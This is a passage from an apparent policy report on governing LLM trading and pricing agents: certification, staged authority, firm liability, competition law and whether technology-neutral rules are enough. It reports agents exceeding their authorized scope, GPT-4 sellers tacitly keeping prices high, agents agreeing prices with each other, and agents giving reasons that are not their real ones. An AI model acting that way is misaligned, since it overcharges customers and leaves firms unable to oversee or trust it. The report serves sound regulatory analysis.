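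A different proposal is to certify the agent before it can make any market decisions. Supporters can argue that this would catch gross failures before they harm customers. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) treats trading systems as safety-critical but warns that formal checks are of little value without a precise model of the market around them. Nobody has such a model, and other traders change their behaviour. Suppliers also update hosted models, sometimes without notice, so the agent in use may differ from the one that was certified.

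Certifying each action looks more useful than licensing agents, because it applies the rules to the order the agent is about to send. But certification, like the authority checks described earlier, would not have stopped the twenty investors' agents from selling. A licence could make sense as one condition for giving an agent more authority, if it lapsed whenever the agent's model changed.

### Widening an agent's authority in stages

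Mills describes five roles for a person working with an AI system. An operator uses it as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. Someone who treats it as a consultant considers its recommendations but makes the decision. An approver authorises actions it has prepared, and an observer watches while it acts within agreed limits. A firm can use the last three roles as stages when releasing a system.

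| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on | Reason to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend trades that a person places | Its advice stays within the mandate and does better than a simple rule | – |
| Approval | Prepare orders for a person to approve | The approver finds few real errors and catches most planted ones | The approver starts to reject more orders |
| Narrow authority | Trade up to £1,000 a day in ten large companies | No breach in 3,000 orders, and safe behaviour in a simulated crash | Any breach, or a mismatch with the broker's records |
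| Wider authority | Trade up to £10,000 a day | – | A change of model, prompt or tools |

If an agent makes n independent decisions without a breach, the tester can be about 95% confident only that its true breach rate is below 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 orders, that limit is 0.1%. An agent that places 500 orders a day would, at that rate, still commit a breach every two days on average. Orders placed in the same calm month are far from independent, so the table adds a simulated crash.

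The EU's RTS 6 already requires a firm to set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm. These cover the number of instruments, the size and number of orders, the positions and the number of trading venues. RTS 6 does not specify when to widen those limits. Ren and colleagues suggest basing an agent's risk rating on what it does, such as which tools it uses and how often people override it. None of the studies they reviewed rates an agent this way.

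Returning agents to an earlier stage of authority can cause trouble in a falling market. If every firm withdraws its agents' authority at the same level of volatility, the agents that were buying all stop at once. Firms could instead reduce order sizes gradually, and reserve an immediate stop for an agent that has broken a rule.

### Who answers for an agent's conduct

Financial regulators generally hold the firm responsible for its agent's actions, since the agent has no money or licence to lose. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarises what US and EU rules require of firms that trade by algorithm, including pre-trade limits, kill switches, surveillance for manipulation and thorough records.

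A firm keeps these duties when it buys the software from someone else. According to Ren and colleagues, the EU's markets regulator said in February 2026 that a firm remains fully responsible for third-party algorithms. If a supplier's update made an agent exceed its limits, the firm would still have to answer to the regulator. Its contract with the supplier would determine whether it could recover its losses from them. This standard is demanding for the many UK firms that rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

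In the UK, the Senior Managers Regime also makes named executives accountable for their areas of a firm. Mills concludes that the regime still applies to AI and reports that no firm asked to change it. But firms have to work out what an executive can reasonably be expected to control when a model changes often and depends on outside suppliers. The records described above would help show whether the executive set sensible limits and responded to warnings.

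US banks have less specific guidance. The regulators' new standard for managing model risk, which took effect in April 2026, does not cover generative or agentic AI, so banks have to rely on more general rules. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has warned about agents that go beyond what a user authorized or intended, and it expects firms to test and monitor agents.

Consumers who use an agent from outside the financial industry may have the least protection. Mills found that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, although few know that formal routes to compensation will not apply. If such an agent moves a customer's savings into an unsuitable product, the customer could have no obvious place to complain, because the bank may have followed a valid instruction and the agent's developer may not be a regulated adviser.

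### When high prices break competition law

Competition law treats the same price differently depending on how the sellers arrived at it. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices". Neither generally stops a seller from watching a rival's public prices and deciding alone to match them. The table applies these rules to the two shops that charge £30 for a kettle instead of the competitive £25.

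| How the price reached £30 | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| The owners agree on £30 and tell their agents to charge it | Illegal |
| The agents agree on £30 in messages to each other | Probably illegal for the owners, though courts have little experience of such cases |
| Both shops give private sales data to one supplier, whose software recommends £30 | Possibly illegal, depending on what the shops and the supplier agreed or knew |
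| Each agent learns from public prices that £30 pays | Generally legal |

Customers pay £5 too much in every row. Lawmakers have good reason not to ban the conduct in the last row outright, because a shop cannot easily know what the competitive price would be, and a rule against matching rivals could punish shops that match a price cut.

Recent action in the United States has focused on shared software. In 2024 the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of competing landlords' private data. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, subject to court approval, RealPage agreed to stop using this data when its software calculates rents, to train its models only on data at least 12 months old, and to accept an outside monitor. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

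California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more parties use and that rely on competitors' data. The data need not be private. The law forbids using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it forbids coercing another business into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

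Neither measure clearly covers the GPT-4 sellers that Fish and colleagues tested, which kept prices high without exchanging messages or private data. Because both sellers used the same model, a claimant might argue that the model was a common pricing algorithm under AB 325, but would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

UK financial regulation mostly sets duties for firms without naming the technology they use. Mills finds that this framework "remains sound", and firms that contributed to the review asked for clearer guidance on existing rules rather than a new system. More than 20 frontier models appeared during the review, so a rule written for one kind of model could quickly become outdated.

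The House of Commons Treasury Committee was more critical, accusing the regulators of a "wait and see" approach that exposes the public to potentially serious harm (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). Breeden rejected that description in April (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank pointed to its scenario analysis and to planned tests of herding among agents (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Also in April, its Financial Policy Committee asked the Bank and the FCA for specific work on agents in payments and markets (The Corporate Law Journal, *FPC’s April Warning*).

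By June, Breeden was questioning the framework too, saying that it had not been designed with autonomous agents in mind and that regulators must keep asking whether it is sufficient. The Bank of England's November report linked more capable agents to rising cyber and operational risks and to firms' growing dependence on common technology. The committee called for safeguards to grow with agents' authority but didn't specify which safeguards each level of authority needs.

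International work is also at the level of principles. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, called on institutions in June to build safeguards against AI risks. The FSB put its proposed practices out for consultation. Business Quarter counts 12 of them, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. FSB practices bind firms only if national authorities adopt them. Mills's seven recommendations likewise depend on decisions by the FCA.

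Ren and colleagues make the strongest argument that a rule's neutral wording can hide how poorly it fits LLM agents. They identify three assumptions behind existing rules for algorithms: that someone has written down the logic of each decision, that the system's state is the firm's own account book, and that an approved version behaves the same way until the firm changes it. An LLM agent can violate all three, because the reasons it gives may not be the real ones, its memory may contain false beliefs, and its supplier may replace the model.

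These problems call for some rules specific to AI agents, such as a duty to record which model version made each decision. Existing rules already cover an agent that trades on inside information, because its firm has broken the law. Other gaps have little to do with AI. For example, existing rules would not stop twenty lawful sales at the same price, whether LLMs or much simpler programs placed them. A rule that made firms vary their selling thresholds could address this without mentioning AI.
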